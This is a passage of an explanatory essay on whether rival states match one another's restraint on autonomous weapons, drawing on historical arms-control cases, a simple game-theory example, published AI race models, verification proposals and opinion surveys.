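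China had begun first and had a blinding laser to sell, the ZM-87, yet it joined the protocol banning such weapons in 1998 and reportedly stopped making the ZM-87 in 2000, after about two dozen. American officers suspected that North Korea shone one at their helicopters in 2003. China gave up a working weapon, but the protocol still allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily or damage sensors, so armies kept most of the military benefit. In 2016 China cited the protocol as a model for a treaty on the use of autonomous weapons.

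The clearest case of a rival matching another state's restraint came in 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons, including the neutron warheads, and remove others from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992.

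In 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw many of their short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The American weapons had lost much of their purpose because their likely targets were in countries that had just left the Soviet camp. Both leaders feared that the Soviet Union would lose control of its warheads as it broke up, and hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev only weeks earlier. Outsiders know of the withdrawals mainly from the announcements and later estimates. Russia removed thousands of warheads, but American officials have accused it of not keeping all its promises, and analysts think it still has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range weapons, compared with about 200 American ones.

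### When rivals returned restraint

| Weapon | Value to the rival | Danger to its owner | Ease of hiding | Had the rival begun? | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germ weapons, 1969 | Disputed in Moscow, then judged high | Leaks, mostly harming civilians | Easy | Yes, in 1928 | Secret expansion |
| Nuclear-powered cruise missile, 1964 | Low until American missile defences grew | High, especially in tests | Hard to test in secret | Only related reactor work | Built one decades later |
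| Neutron bomb, 1978 | Low | Like other nuclear weapons | Easy to hide among other warheads | Yes, it had tested one | Promised not to produce it |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Modest | Small | Easy until offered for sale | Yes | Joined the ban |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Falling | High while the state was collapsing | Easy | Yes, it had thousands | Withdrew most |

Whether a rival had already started work on a weapon does not predict well whether it held back. Soviet and Chinese engineers had begun work on four of the five weapons, and their governments still held back from some of them. Soviet scientists could cheat for 20 years because their work was easy to hide, but that does not explain why anyone wanted them to cheat. Short-range nuclear warheads are also easy to hide, and Moscow gave up most of them.

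Military value better explains when rivals returned restraint. They did so when they had little use for the weapon, or when a ban left them most of its benefits. Danger to the owner influenced leaders when they felt it themselves, as in 1991. It had much less influence on the Soviet germ programme, where accidents killed ordinary people and were kept secret. Smallpox escaped from a test site in the Aral Sea in the early 1970s and killed several people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60. Soviet officials moved production to Kazakhstan and continued the programme.

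In these respects, small attack drones that choose their own targets are more like germ weapons than blinding lasers. Russia finds them useful because they can work despite jamming, their mistakes mostly harm Ukrainians, and their essential component is software. A fully automatic nuclear launch system is more like the weapons that states gave up in 1991, because it would add little military value and its failure could kill the leaders who ordered it.

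### What Scharre and Lamberth conclude from 44 cases

Writers on AI arms control have used this history mainly to work out what kind of agreement might last. Scharre and Lamberth compiled the fullest list, which covers 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster bombs. They rate 24 as successful or largely successful and six as failures. Three were short-lived, three have unknown results, and the other eight had mixed results, collapsed or are now under threat.

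The total is less encouraging than it looks. The list counts the convention on biological weapons as "generally successful, with some exceptions". Most states complied, but the main exception was the Soviet Union, the rival that the United States most needed to restrain. The successes also include bans on weapons in Antarctica and on the moon, where nobody had much reason to put them. Only three entries, on neutron bombs, anti-satellite weapons and a saw-edged German bayonet, involve restraint without any formal rule. The others are mostly evidence of whether states obey agreements, not of how a rival reacts when one state holds back alone.

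In their view, states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, and military value matters more. An agreement then needs clear limits that armies can obey, a way to check whether others comply, and preferably few parties. They think fear of retaliation restrains armies in wartime more than law does. In the Second World War, Germany killed enormous numbers of people with gas but never used it against an enemy that could retaliate with it. This kind of restraint required both sides to keep gas in store. A country that gives up a weapon completely has to rely on some other threat, as the United States did after 1969.

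Scharre and Lamberth found that total bans usually lasted better than rules about when a military may use a weapon. Submarine warfare is an example of why such rules fail. Before the First World War, naval law required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to provide for the crew's safety. German submarines mostly obeyed at first. But a submarine has to surface to give a warning, which makes it vulnerable, and it has no room for prisoners. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to ram surfaced submarines. In 1915 Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning, including the liner Lusitania. It held back for a time after American protests, but in January 1917 it declared unrestricted submarine warfare against Britain. Governments reaffirmed the old rules in 1930 and 1936 but abandoned them in the Second World War, and the US Navy did so within hours of the attack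 on Pearl Harbor.

A rule that a person must approve each drone attack has the same weakness, because the radio link it requires exposes the drone to jamming, much as surfacing exposed the submarine to guns. Even commanders who sincerely accepted the rule will be tempted to drop it. A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people might last longer because it doesn't depend on a radio link, but outsiders would still find it hard to check compliance.

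### How far the comparison holds

Software makes compliance harder to check than it was for any of the older weapons. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a state could pass an inspection and then install different software after the inspectors left. They suggest that states could instead limit things that are visible and hard to change, such as a drone's size or range. For example, a treaty could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. States have similarly banned whole classes of missiles because they could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. But Russia and Ukraine now depend on small armed drones, so such a ban has little chance while the war lasts.

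Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, still thought that governments could improve the odds of later agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), written mainly under contract to OpenAI, is also hopeful about inspections, because the strongest system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, although weaker earlier ones did fail. But that optimism applies mostly to AI that needs huge amounts of computing power to develop, whereas the V2U runs on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

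Histories of weapons bans can include only the violations that have been discovered. In 1988 a historian could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success with few doubts, because Western governments had suspicions but no defector had yet revealed the Soviet programme. Some of the bans now considered successful may also have been secretly violated. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says that even the best bans failed to stop rogue regimes and terrorists. That leaves out the most serious violator, the Soviet Union, which was a superpower and one of the three governments formally responsible for looking after the convention.

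Autonomous weapons are in one respect easier to discover than germ weapons, because armies use them. The Soviet Union never used its engineered germs in a war, so enemy specialists had nothing like the drone wreckage in Ukraine to examine. But China could keep the software for autonomous weapons secret until a war began.

The five cases are too few to support a statistical conclusion, and people chose them knowing the results. People who expect rivals to cheat usually cite biological weapons, while those who want a treaty cite blinding lasers. Nobody can list the weapons that rivals considered and dropped because another state had held back, since those decisions may have left no record. The states have also changed, as Putin's government differs from Gorbachev's and China has far more money and engineers than it did when it joined the protocol on blinding lasers.

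Software may also make restraint less risky for the state that holds back. After the United States destroyed its biological weapons, it would have needed years to rebuild its stocks. A state that builds drones with an autonomous attack mode but leaves it switched off could turn that mode on much faster, if it had already trained and tested the software. Its rivals would know this and could reasonably doubt that it had given up anything.

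## Why a rival might match, ignore or exploit restraint

A rival may build the weapon because it doubts the other state's restraint and wants to take precautions, because it wants the weapon whatever anyone else does, or because it sees a chance to be the only state that has it. People who say "they would build it anyway" seldom say which of these they mean, although each calls for a different response.

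### The claim that rivals will build regardless

The best-known official version of the claim comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel that Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. In March 2021 the commission advised the United States to oppose a treaty banning autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, argues that Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would mostly constrain countries that obey the law.

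The commission gave little evidence for this prediction. It noted that Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots to Syria and that the Chinese company Ziyan advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as able to carry out lethal strikes by itself. The robots suggest that Russia will field weapons that work badly, but neither example is evidence of how Russia or China would respond to American restraint.

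Work had a broader reason for expecting rivals to go further. In December 2015, as deputy secretary of defence, he hypothesised that authoritarian governments that distrust people would "naturally gravitate toward totally automated solutions", according to Defense One's *The Pentagon is Nervous about Russian and Chinese Killer Robots* (2015). He cited Soviet plans for a fully automated network linking sensors to long-range weapons. The Daily Herald reported his view that such governments might like autonomous weapons because such weapons would leave decisions to a handful of leaders. But the Soviet leadership seems to have kept people even in its nuclear retaliation system.

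Campaigners answered Work by pointing to the growing number of states that wanted a treaty. That was a weak reply, because his argument was about the strongest military powers. Breaking Defense (2019) noted that none of the 29 governments then backing a ban was among them.

Scharre disputes that an AI arms race is under way. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which rivals in an arms race raise military spending by more than 10% a year, compared with a normal 4 to 5%. One estimate put American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military that learns to use the technology. He is right about the budgets, but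 they are a poor guide to autonomous drones, because an army could add an attack mode to cheap drones without any visible rise in spending.

The commission still wanted Russia and China to pledge that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, even though it admitted that nobody could verify the pledge. It argued that countries would have less incentive to build risky launch systems if they were confident their rivals were not building them. It did not explain why the same reasoning could never apply to a conventional weapon. One possible reason is that a faulty nuclear launch system is far more dangerous to its owner than a faulty drone.

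### A worked example

Suppose two states each decide whether to build an autonomous weapon or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 3. If both build, each scores 2, because neither gains an advantage and both have paid for the weapon. If only one builds, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Any state that builds then subtracts *c*, the harm it expects to bring on itself, for example by shooting down its own aircraft. The numbers are invented, but they help us work out which conclusions follow from which assumptions.

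| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The state builds | 4 − *c* | 2 − *c* |

The best choice depends on *c*:

| *c* | Hold back or build, if the rival holds back | Hold back or build, if the rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 or 3.2 | 0 or 1.2 | Build |
| 1.5 | 3 or 2.5 | 0 or 0.5 | Do what the rival does |
| 2.2 | 3 or 1.8 | 0 or −0.2 | Hold back |

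If *c* is below 1, a state builds regardless of what its rival does. Two such states score less than 2 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. One state's restraint would not lead its rival to hold back, but an agreement that both could enforce would leave both better off.

If *c* is between 1 and 2, a state wants to do whatever its rival does, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. For a state with a *c* of 1.5, holding back scores 3*p* on average, and building scores 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − 1.5 = 2*p* + 0.5. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is more than one half. The general threshold is 2 − *c*, so the more a state fears owning a weapon, the less reassurance it needs. A state with a *c* of 1.1 has to be more than 90% sure that its rival will hold back, while one with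 a *c* of 1.9 has to be only more than 10% sure. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

With these scores, a rival copies another state's visible restraint only if its own *c* is between 1 and 2. If *c* is above 2, it would have held back anyway.

Two states seldom judge the risk to be the same. Suppose the rival puts *c* at 0.8 and will build regardless. A state that puts *c* at 1.5 scores 0.5 if it builds too and 0 if it holds back, so the rival's decision to build leads it to build as well. A state that puts *c* at 2.2 would score −0.2 by building, so it holds back, even though only the rival then has the weapon. Both states would be right to say of the rival, "They would build it anyway," but that is a good reason to build only for the state at 1.5.

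In this example, one state's restraint never causes a rival to build. That would happen only if having the weapon alone were worth more. If building alone scored 6, a rival with a *c* of 2.5 would get 3.5 by building while the other state held back, but −0.5 if both built, so it would build only if it expected to be the only one. A weapon that works best against an unprepared enemy could have payoffs like these, and surprise may have been part of the appeal of germ weapons in Moscow.

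### What the example leaves out

The scores leave out harm to anyone outside the two states. Two countries that each put *c* at 0.3 would both build and score 1.7, even if their weapons killed thousands of people in a third country. Conscience, allies or the threat of sanctions can make a government care about those deaths, which would raise *c*.

The example also leaves out secrecy. A state that builds in secret can score 4 − *c* as long as its rival believes it is holding back. Secrecy therefore makes building more attractive and honest restraint harder to recognise.

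Governments make these decisions repeatedly, which can favour restraint. Suppose two states with a *c* of 0.8 choose again every year and have agreed to hold back as long as the other does. A state that cheats scores 3.2 a year instead of 3 until its rival finds out, and then both build and score 1.2. Cheating therefore gains 0.2 for each year it stays hidden and loses 1.8 for each year after that. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons for about 20 years. In this example, cheating for that long would gain 4 points, and a little over two years of open competition would cancel the gain.

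The calculation favours restraint, but only if there are later years and leaders care about them. A government that expects to win a war before anyone can respond has little to lose by cheating. The germ programme grew partly out of the ambitions of individual generals and scientists, who may not have considered the country's long-term losses at all.

### The security dilemma

Rivals can also arm against each other when neither wants to attack, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis defined it in 1978 as a situation in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. In the example, if one state builds only for protection while its rival holds back, the rival still drops from 3 to 0, and it cannot know that the purpose was defensive.

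Charles Glaser, another political scientist, pointed out that making a rival less secure is not necessarily bad, since it may deter an attack. It becomes a problem if the rival arms in response and leaves the first state no safer, or less safe, than before. Glaser thinks arming can still be sensible in some of these cases, and that restraint or arms control is better in others. A planner therefore has to predict the rival's response, which people who say "they would build it anyway" simply assume.

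In 2016 Work raised the problem of speed. If "our competitors go to Terminators", he said, and the machines make decisions faster than people, "even if they're bad, how would we respond?" Scharre quotes this in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* and thinks each side might automate more to keep up, until neither had gained an advantage and people had lost control of the fighting. He compares this to the stock market, where very fast automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but war has no regulator who could impose a similar halt.

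Jervis thought the security dilemma was milder when states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles threatens only those who attack the ship, but a munition that searches for tanks could defend a border or support an invasion. This is a reason to hold back from wide-area munitions before close-in defences, which the American directive already treats more leniently.

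Scharre also worries that belief in a race will lead armies to skip tests. Schedule pressure led the programme for the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, so an army can skip tests even without a rival. If it also feared falling behind China, it would have one more reason to underestimate *c*.

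Scharre, who criticizes the idea of an AI arms race, wants better testing, less talk of a race and spending on safety that other governments would notice. He does not conclude that the United States should refrain from using military AI.

### Published models of racing under risk

Most published models are about a race to build AI far more capable than people, not about drones, but they are useful here because they show which assumptions lead to a race.

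*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down to make its AI safer loses security if its rival carries on, so both race. This conclusion follows almost entirely from the definition, which leaves out the harm from accidents. That is equivalent to setting *c* to zero in the worked example. The paper justifies this by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control over AI comes later. Governments may well think that way, especially in a war, but the model assumes they do, so it can't show that they have to.

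An older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman includes accidents. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Lower safety improves its chance of winning. Without a disaster, the winner scores 1 and each loser scores 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Losing is as good as winning when *e* is 0, so nobody has a reason to lower safety, and as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. When one competitor lowers its safety, that encourages the others to lower theirs.

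Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a safer but weaker version, or deploy a powerful version that might cause a disaster for both. When the states are very hostile and the gap between them is fairly small, the state behind gambles on the powerful version, and the danger falls if it catches up. When they are less hostile, or the gap is large, the state behind waits, and a closer race is more dangerous. The leader's restraint might make a hostile rival less reckless if it lets that rival catch up, although the model depends on the leader also staying worried about safety.

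Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states become willing to use it. In the worked example, two states that both put *c* at 2.2 hold back and score 3 each. If engineers cut the risk to 0.9, both build and score only 1.1. Better target recognition could have this effect on loitering munitions. But once both sides have the weapon, further safety improvements only help.

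The outcome also depends on who an accident harms. In the worked example, a builder harms only itself. Suppose instead that any builder puts both states in the same danger, and a second builder adds nothing to it. A state with a *c* of 2.2 that holds back while its rival builds now scores −2.2, but would score −0.2 if it built too. It bears the danger either way, so it does better with the weapon. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), about AI that improves itself, uses a very similar game. In that game, a large enough risk makes each country hold back even if the other builds, provided the two countries' risks add up. Otherwise, the same risk produces a stag hunt.

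Friendly fire mainly harms the state that owns the weapon, so that state has a reason to hold back even if its rival does not. An accidental war harms both states, but if each had an automatic retaliation system, either system could raise a false alarm. The risks from the two systems would largely add up, so one state's restraint would still lower the total risk.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if a catastrophe would hit everyone and the winner takes nearly everything, rational states may deploy a technology even when they expect it to leave them worse off. A higher risk widens the range of conditions in which this happens. The paper suggests that autonomous weapons may be an example, but they don't fit its assumptions well. Russia has apparently fielded a drone that picks its own targets and Ukraine is testing such drones, yet neither has gained a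 lasting advantage. A state that comes second can still copy the software or learn to jam, hide from or shoot down the drones.

Restraint is more plausible in other models. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), states race or pause depending on how much they expect to lose by racing, and pausing can serve their own interests. The leading state can pause because it is ahead, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. In one simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if two countries race at full speed, 29% if only one pauses, and 27% if both pause for 12 months while continuing safety research. Nearly all the benefit comes from one country's pause, but that country falls behind, so it may refuse to pause without the other.

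Whether rivals match each other's restraint also depends on whether they can see it. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their competitors stop. If they cannot reliably see whether the others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping another will quit first. Two armies that both dislike a weapon could keep building it for the same reason.

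### Making restraint believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how a state could convince a suspicious rival of its good intentions. It imagines that the United States has acquired AI powerful enough to overwhelm its adversaries and wants to assure them that it will not use it to threaten their survival, because otherwise an adversary might attack first. The paper is about restraint in using AI, but a state that holds back from building autonomous weapons faces a similar problem, because a state that planned to cheat would make the same promises.

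A promise is more believable if a state would lose a lot by breaking it. In one model, a public commitment works only if that loss is at least as large as the gain from exploiting the advantage. This condition is hard to meet if the gain is world domination, but a slightly better drone offers much less. In the worked example, a rival with a *c* of 0.8 gains only 0.2 by building while the other state holds back. If breaking its word also lost it 0.3 in trade or reputation, its *c* would in effect rise to 1.1, and it would do better to match the other state's restraint. It would suffer that loss only if it were caught.

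Spending money to look peaceful works less well than putting up a deposit that the state loses if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state would spend the money too, since it has more to gain from being trusted. As an example of a deposit, they suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country that could seize or destroy them, though they admit that this is far outside normal policy.

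Even a costly promise may not last. A state might stop caring about its reputation once it is strong enough, or a new government might have different aims, as the order to rewrite the Pentagon's autonomy directive shows. Patell and Guest warn that even an update meant to reassure rivals could alarm them, because they might take it as a sign that the United States had made a breakthrough. An update that aims to remove barriers is more likely to worry them.

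A state could also make some uses of a weapon physically difficult. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and weapons that switch themselves off outside a set area. The area limit is simpler because the weapon only has to determine its location, not who started the war. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use. But an army could remove a software lock from a drone or keep a second stock without locks. An enemy might also fake satellite signals to give a drone the wrong position.

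### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

NSCAI argued that states had no practical way to prove whether a weapon was autonomous. Foreign inspectors would need short-notice access to its code, which no army would allow, because the code could show an enemy how to defeat the weapon. Ferguson's *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) goes further and calls reliable verification "nearly impossible", since a state can hide or falsify software and training data, and inspections would create an opportunity to spy. Ferguson invests in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, which could lose money if governments limited AI, but his point about spying is sound. Even so, he thinks the United States and China could cooperate to stop AI from starting a war by accident.

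Inspectors would have to establish that the weapons they were shown could not choose their own targets and that the state was not hiding others that could. The second is usually harder to prove. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because making bomb material requires large or unusual facilities, whereas a workshop can assemble a small drone from ordinary parts.

States also disagree about what the inspectors should look for. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue that "human-in-the-loop" is becoming a meaningless phrase, because it can describe a person who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. They want governments and manufacturers to disclose how autonomous their weapons are, and states to agree on which levels of autonomy are acceptable. Disclosure would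 cost less than inspection, but rivals would have to trust each other's reports.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a more checkable system in 2013. Each time an operator used a remotely controlled weapon, the military would save the video, the time and the operator's identity in a file, then send an international agency a short code calculated from that file. If another state later claimed that the weapon had acted alone, the military would hand over the file, and the agency would recalculate the code. Any change to the file would produce a different code, so the agency would detect later tampering. The military could keep its software secret. However, the system would not reveal undeclared weapons, and a military might fake a file before sending the code.

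NSCAI recommended that the defence and energy departments develop technology to show other countries that a weapon worked as intended without giving away sensitive details. Such a tool could be useful well before it was perfect, because in the worked example a rival with a *c* of 1.5 needs only a better than even chance that the other state is holding back to hold back too. But for weapons that commanders find safe and useful, the rival must be almost certain, or no amount of confidence is enough.

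Verification may also fail when it matters most. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that verification slows a race during development but can make its final stage more unstable, when one side is close enough to dash for victory. That dash might take an hour if a drone already has a dormant autonomous mode.

### What research without fielding does to a rival's beliefs

A state that fears being left behind if its rival builds a weapon can hedge by researching and testing the weapon without fielding it, much as RAND advised the US Air Force to do. Hedging makes restraint safer because the state could catch up quickly. Suppose this raises its score for holding back while the rival builds from 0 to 1, and lowers the rival's score for building alone from 4 to 3, before subtracting *c*. A state with a *c* of 1.5 now does better by holding back whatever its rival does. A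 rival with a *c* of 0.8, which used to build regardless, now scores 2.2 by building alone and 3 by holding back too. Both could then get 3, instead of the 0.5 and 1.2 they would have got if both had built.

The rival still has to believe that the research is only a hedge. From outside, a laboratory doing research as a precaution looks much like one that plans to field the weapon next year. With these numbers, the rival does better by holding back only if it is more than 60% sure that the other state will not build. If its spies discover testing, its confidence could easily fall below that level.

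The faster a state can move from research to fielding, the better its hedge protects it and the less its restraint reassures others. A state could deliberately slow this move, for example by building drones whose autonomous mode needs an extra part kept in storage. Spies or satellites would then have a better chance of noticing when soldiers began to fit the part. But the state would lose some of its protection, and its own generals would probably object.

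## What surveys, experiments and war games show

In the worked example above, a state that moderately fears its own weapon does whatever its rival does. Many Americans give pollsters a similar answer. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, describe a Gallup poll in which 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked them to suppose other countries had developed the weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that strong support rose from 12% to 25%, and that Gallup questioned 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025.

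### How many Americans want to match a rival

Support rose by 14 points, so about one American in seven seems to have changed their mind because of what other countries did, while most people kept their opinion. But the 39% who supported the weapons at the start would not necessarily have wanted them if rivals had held back. In the same poll, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, so many of the initial supporters may have assumed that rivals were already building such weapons.

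Gallup also asked the same people both questions, and the second could prompt them to reconsider their first answer. It ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that grew out of NSCAI, the commission that advised the US government to oppose a ban.

Experiments give better evidence, because researchers tell randomly chosen groups different things and compare their answers. In one experiment, reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) found that Americans were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they heard that other countries were doing so. He later told students that moral qualms "go away" when people hear this, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. That was an exaggeration, judging by the 32% who still objected in Gallup's poll.

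The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who had earlier found wide opposition to autonomous weapons, called the experiment biased in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), on the blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that Horowitz had tested only reasons to like the weapons, such as protecting soldiers, and had left out civilian deaths and malfunctions. Horowitz replied on the same blog, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that his point was that opinion depends on context. Both were right, because his experiment showed that opinion can move, but people who hear about a rival's weapons in real life will also hear about accidents.

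DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, repeated the test on 2,500 Americans, who by then knew more about AI. Support again rose when people learned that rivals were developing the weapons, and it also rose when they learned that allies were. Fear of an enemy can't easily explain the increase for allies, so some people may treat other countries' choices as a sign that a weapon is useful or normal.

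News of foreign competition did not change support for global limits on military AI. Another American survey, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, found that 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with a UN agency to enforce it. People can consistently want a treaty and also want to match a rival if there is no treaty. Politicians who cite only the wish to match rivals to justify building the weapons leave out voters' support for a ban.

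Americans also seem to favour researching AI weapons without fielding them. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 49% of 1,976 adults wanted the country to research AI-controlled weapons but not deploy them, 21% wanted to deploy them, and 13% opposed even research. The company interviewed them on 25 February, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, though 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Voters would therefore probably accept the kind of hedge RAND recommended to the Air Force, although Morning Consult did not ask respondents to consider how China might view the research.

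All these findings concern what happens when a rival builds a weapon. They do not show whether support for building one falls when people learn that a rival has cancelled its own, yet the claim that "they would build it anyway" is about how a country responds to a rival's restraint. American answers also cannot show how Chinese or Russian people would react to American restraint.

### Fear of AI in nine countries

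*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports another survey, which the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026. It covered 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland. They rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

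That last use was the least popular in every country, but its average score fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain (3.89). The wording probably raised its scores, since a "defence system" sounds less alarming than a drone that hunts people.

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to let armies use it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support for military AI, after allowing for age, education, hawkishness and other attitudes. Someone who saw the greatest possible risk in AI would therefore score only about 0.6 points higher than someone who saw none. The link between support and belief in AI's benefits was over four times as strong.

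One explanation they offer is the security dilemma. People who think AI is dangerous may also think their own country needs it because its enemies will have it. Another is that people who have thought a lot about AI see both its benefits and its dangers, and think it is too important for an army to ignore. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Some of their other results count against the first one. If fear of rivals drove support for military AI, people who distrusted China should have supported it more, at least in Taiwan and the United States, but trust in China made no clear difference anywhere. Jungherr and colleagues also expected people with more confidence in international rules to support military AI less, but they supported it more. People who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. Rivalry therefore seems to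 matter to some Europeans who feel threatened by Russia, but the survey is weak evidence that people everywhere want to match their rivals.

### Opinion in China and Russia

Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI in the nine-country survey was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Chinese respondents were among the more favourable, but nothing in the survey suggests that Chinese people see military AI fundamentally differently from Americans or Germans.

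In a December 2018 poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. According to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019), 32% of Chinese respondents supported their use, against 24% of Americans. But Amnesty International reported that majorities were opposed in China (60%), Russia (59%) and the United States (52%). A repeat of the poll in 28 countries two years later found 62% opposed, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021).

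Ipsos collected the Russian figure more than three years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Jungherr and colleagues did not survey Russia. A Russian whose son is at the front may now feel differently about a drone that replaces a soldier. People in both countries may also hesitate to tell a stranger that they disagree with their government, though the 2018 question did not require Chinese respondents to contradict official policy, since China had just proposed a ban on use.

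*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The researchers varied what people learned about the risk of attacking the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries reacted to the risks in similar ways, and the kind of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were again the most supportive of autonomous weapons. If Chinese people share the worry about errors, the concern that shaped LOCAAS is not uniquely American, but Chinese commanders, not the public, would have to act on it.

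### How far public opinion constrains leaders

Some research suggests that public opinion influences the people who choose weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political cost of defying public opinion. That mechanism depends on elections. Chinese and Russian leaders have reasons to avoid popular anger, but they do not have to worry that voters will remove them over a drone programme.

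Experiments on ordinary people may be a fair guide to how officials think. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a comparison of 162 pairs of experiments in which over 98% of the effects ran in the same direction for the public and for elites. But other researchers have found larger gaps between the two groups on nuclear weapons, where mistakes matter most, so the comparison is less reassuring there.

There is less research on military officers. It suggests that worry about an AI arms race, moral beliefs and education can all shape their attitudes. Officers also risk nothing by answering a questionnaire, whereas those who were reluctant to fire TASM had to consider that they might sink a real merchant ship.

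### Whether people believe a threat from a machine

Schwartz and Horowitz tested one reason a leader might want an automated nuclear system, which is that it could make his threats more believable.

In one experiment, British participants imagined that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin first warns NATO not to attack his troops there with missiles or aircraft, without mentioning nuclear weapons. He then threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO attacks them. In one version, he keeps the launch decision himself, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically when Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack. Participants estimated how likely a nuclear launch was and said whether Britain should attack anyway.

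Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. The second and third versions dropped a line stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

| Participants | More believable? | More people willing to back down? | More fear of an accidental launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | Yes, by 13 points |
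| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference | Yes, slightly | No clear difference |

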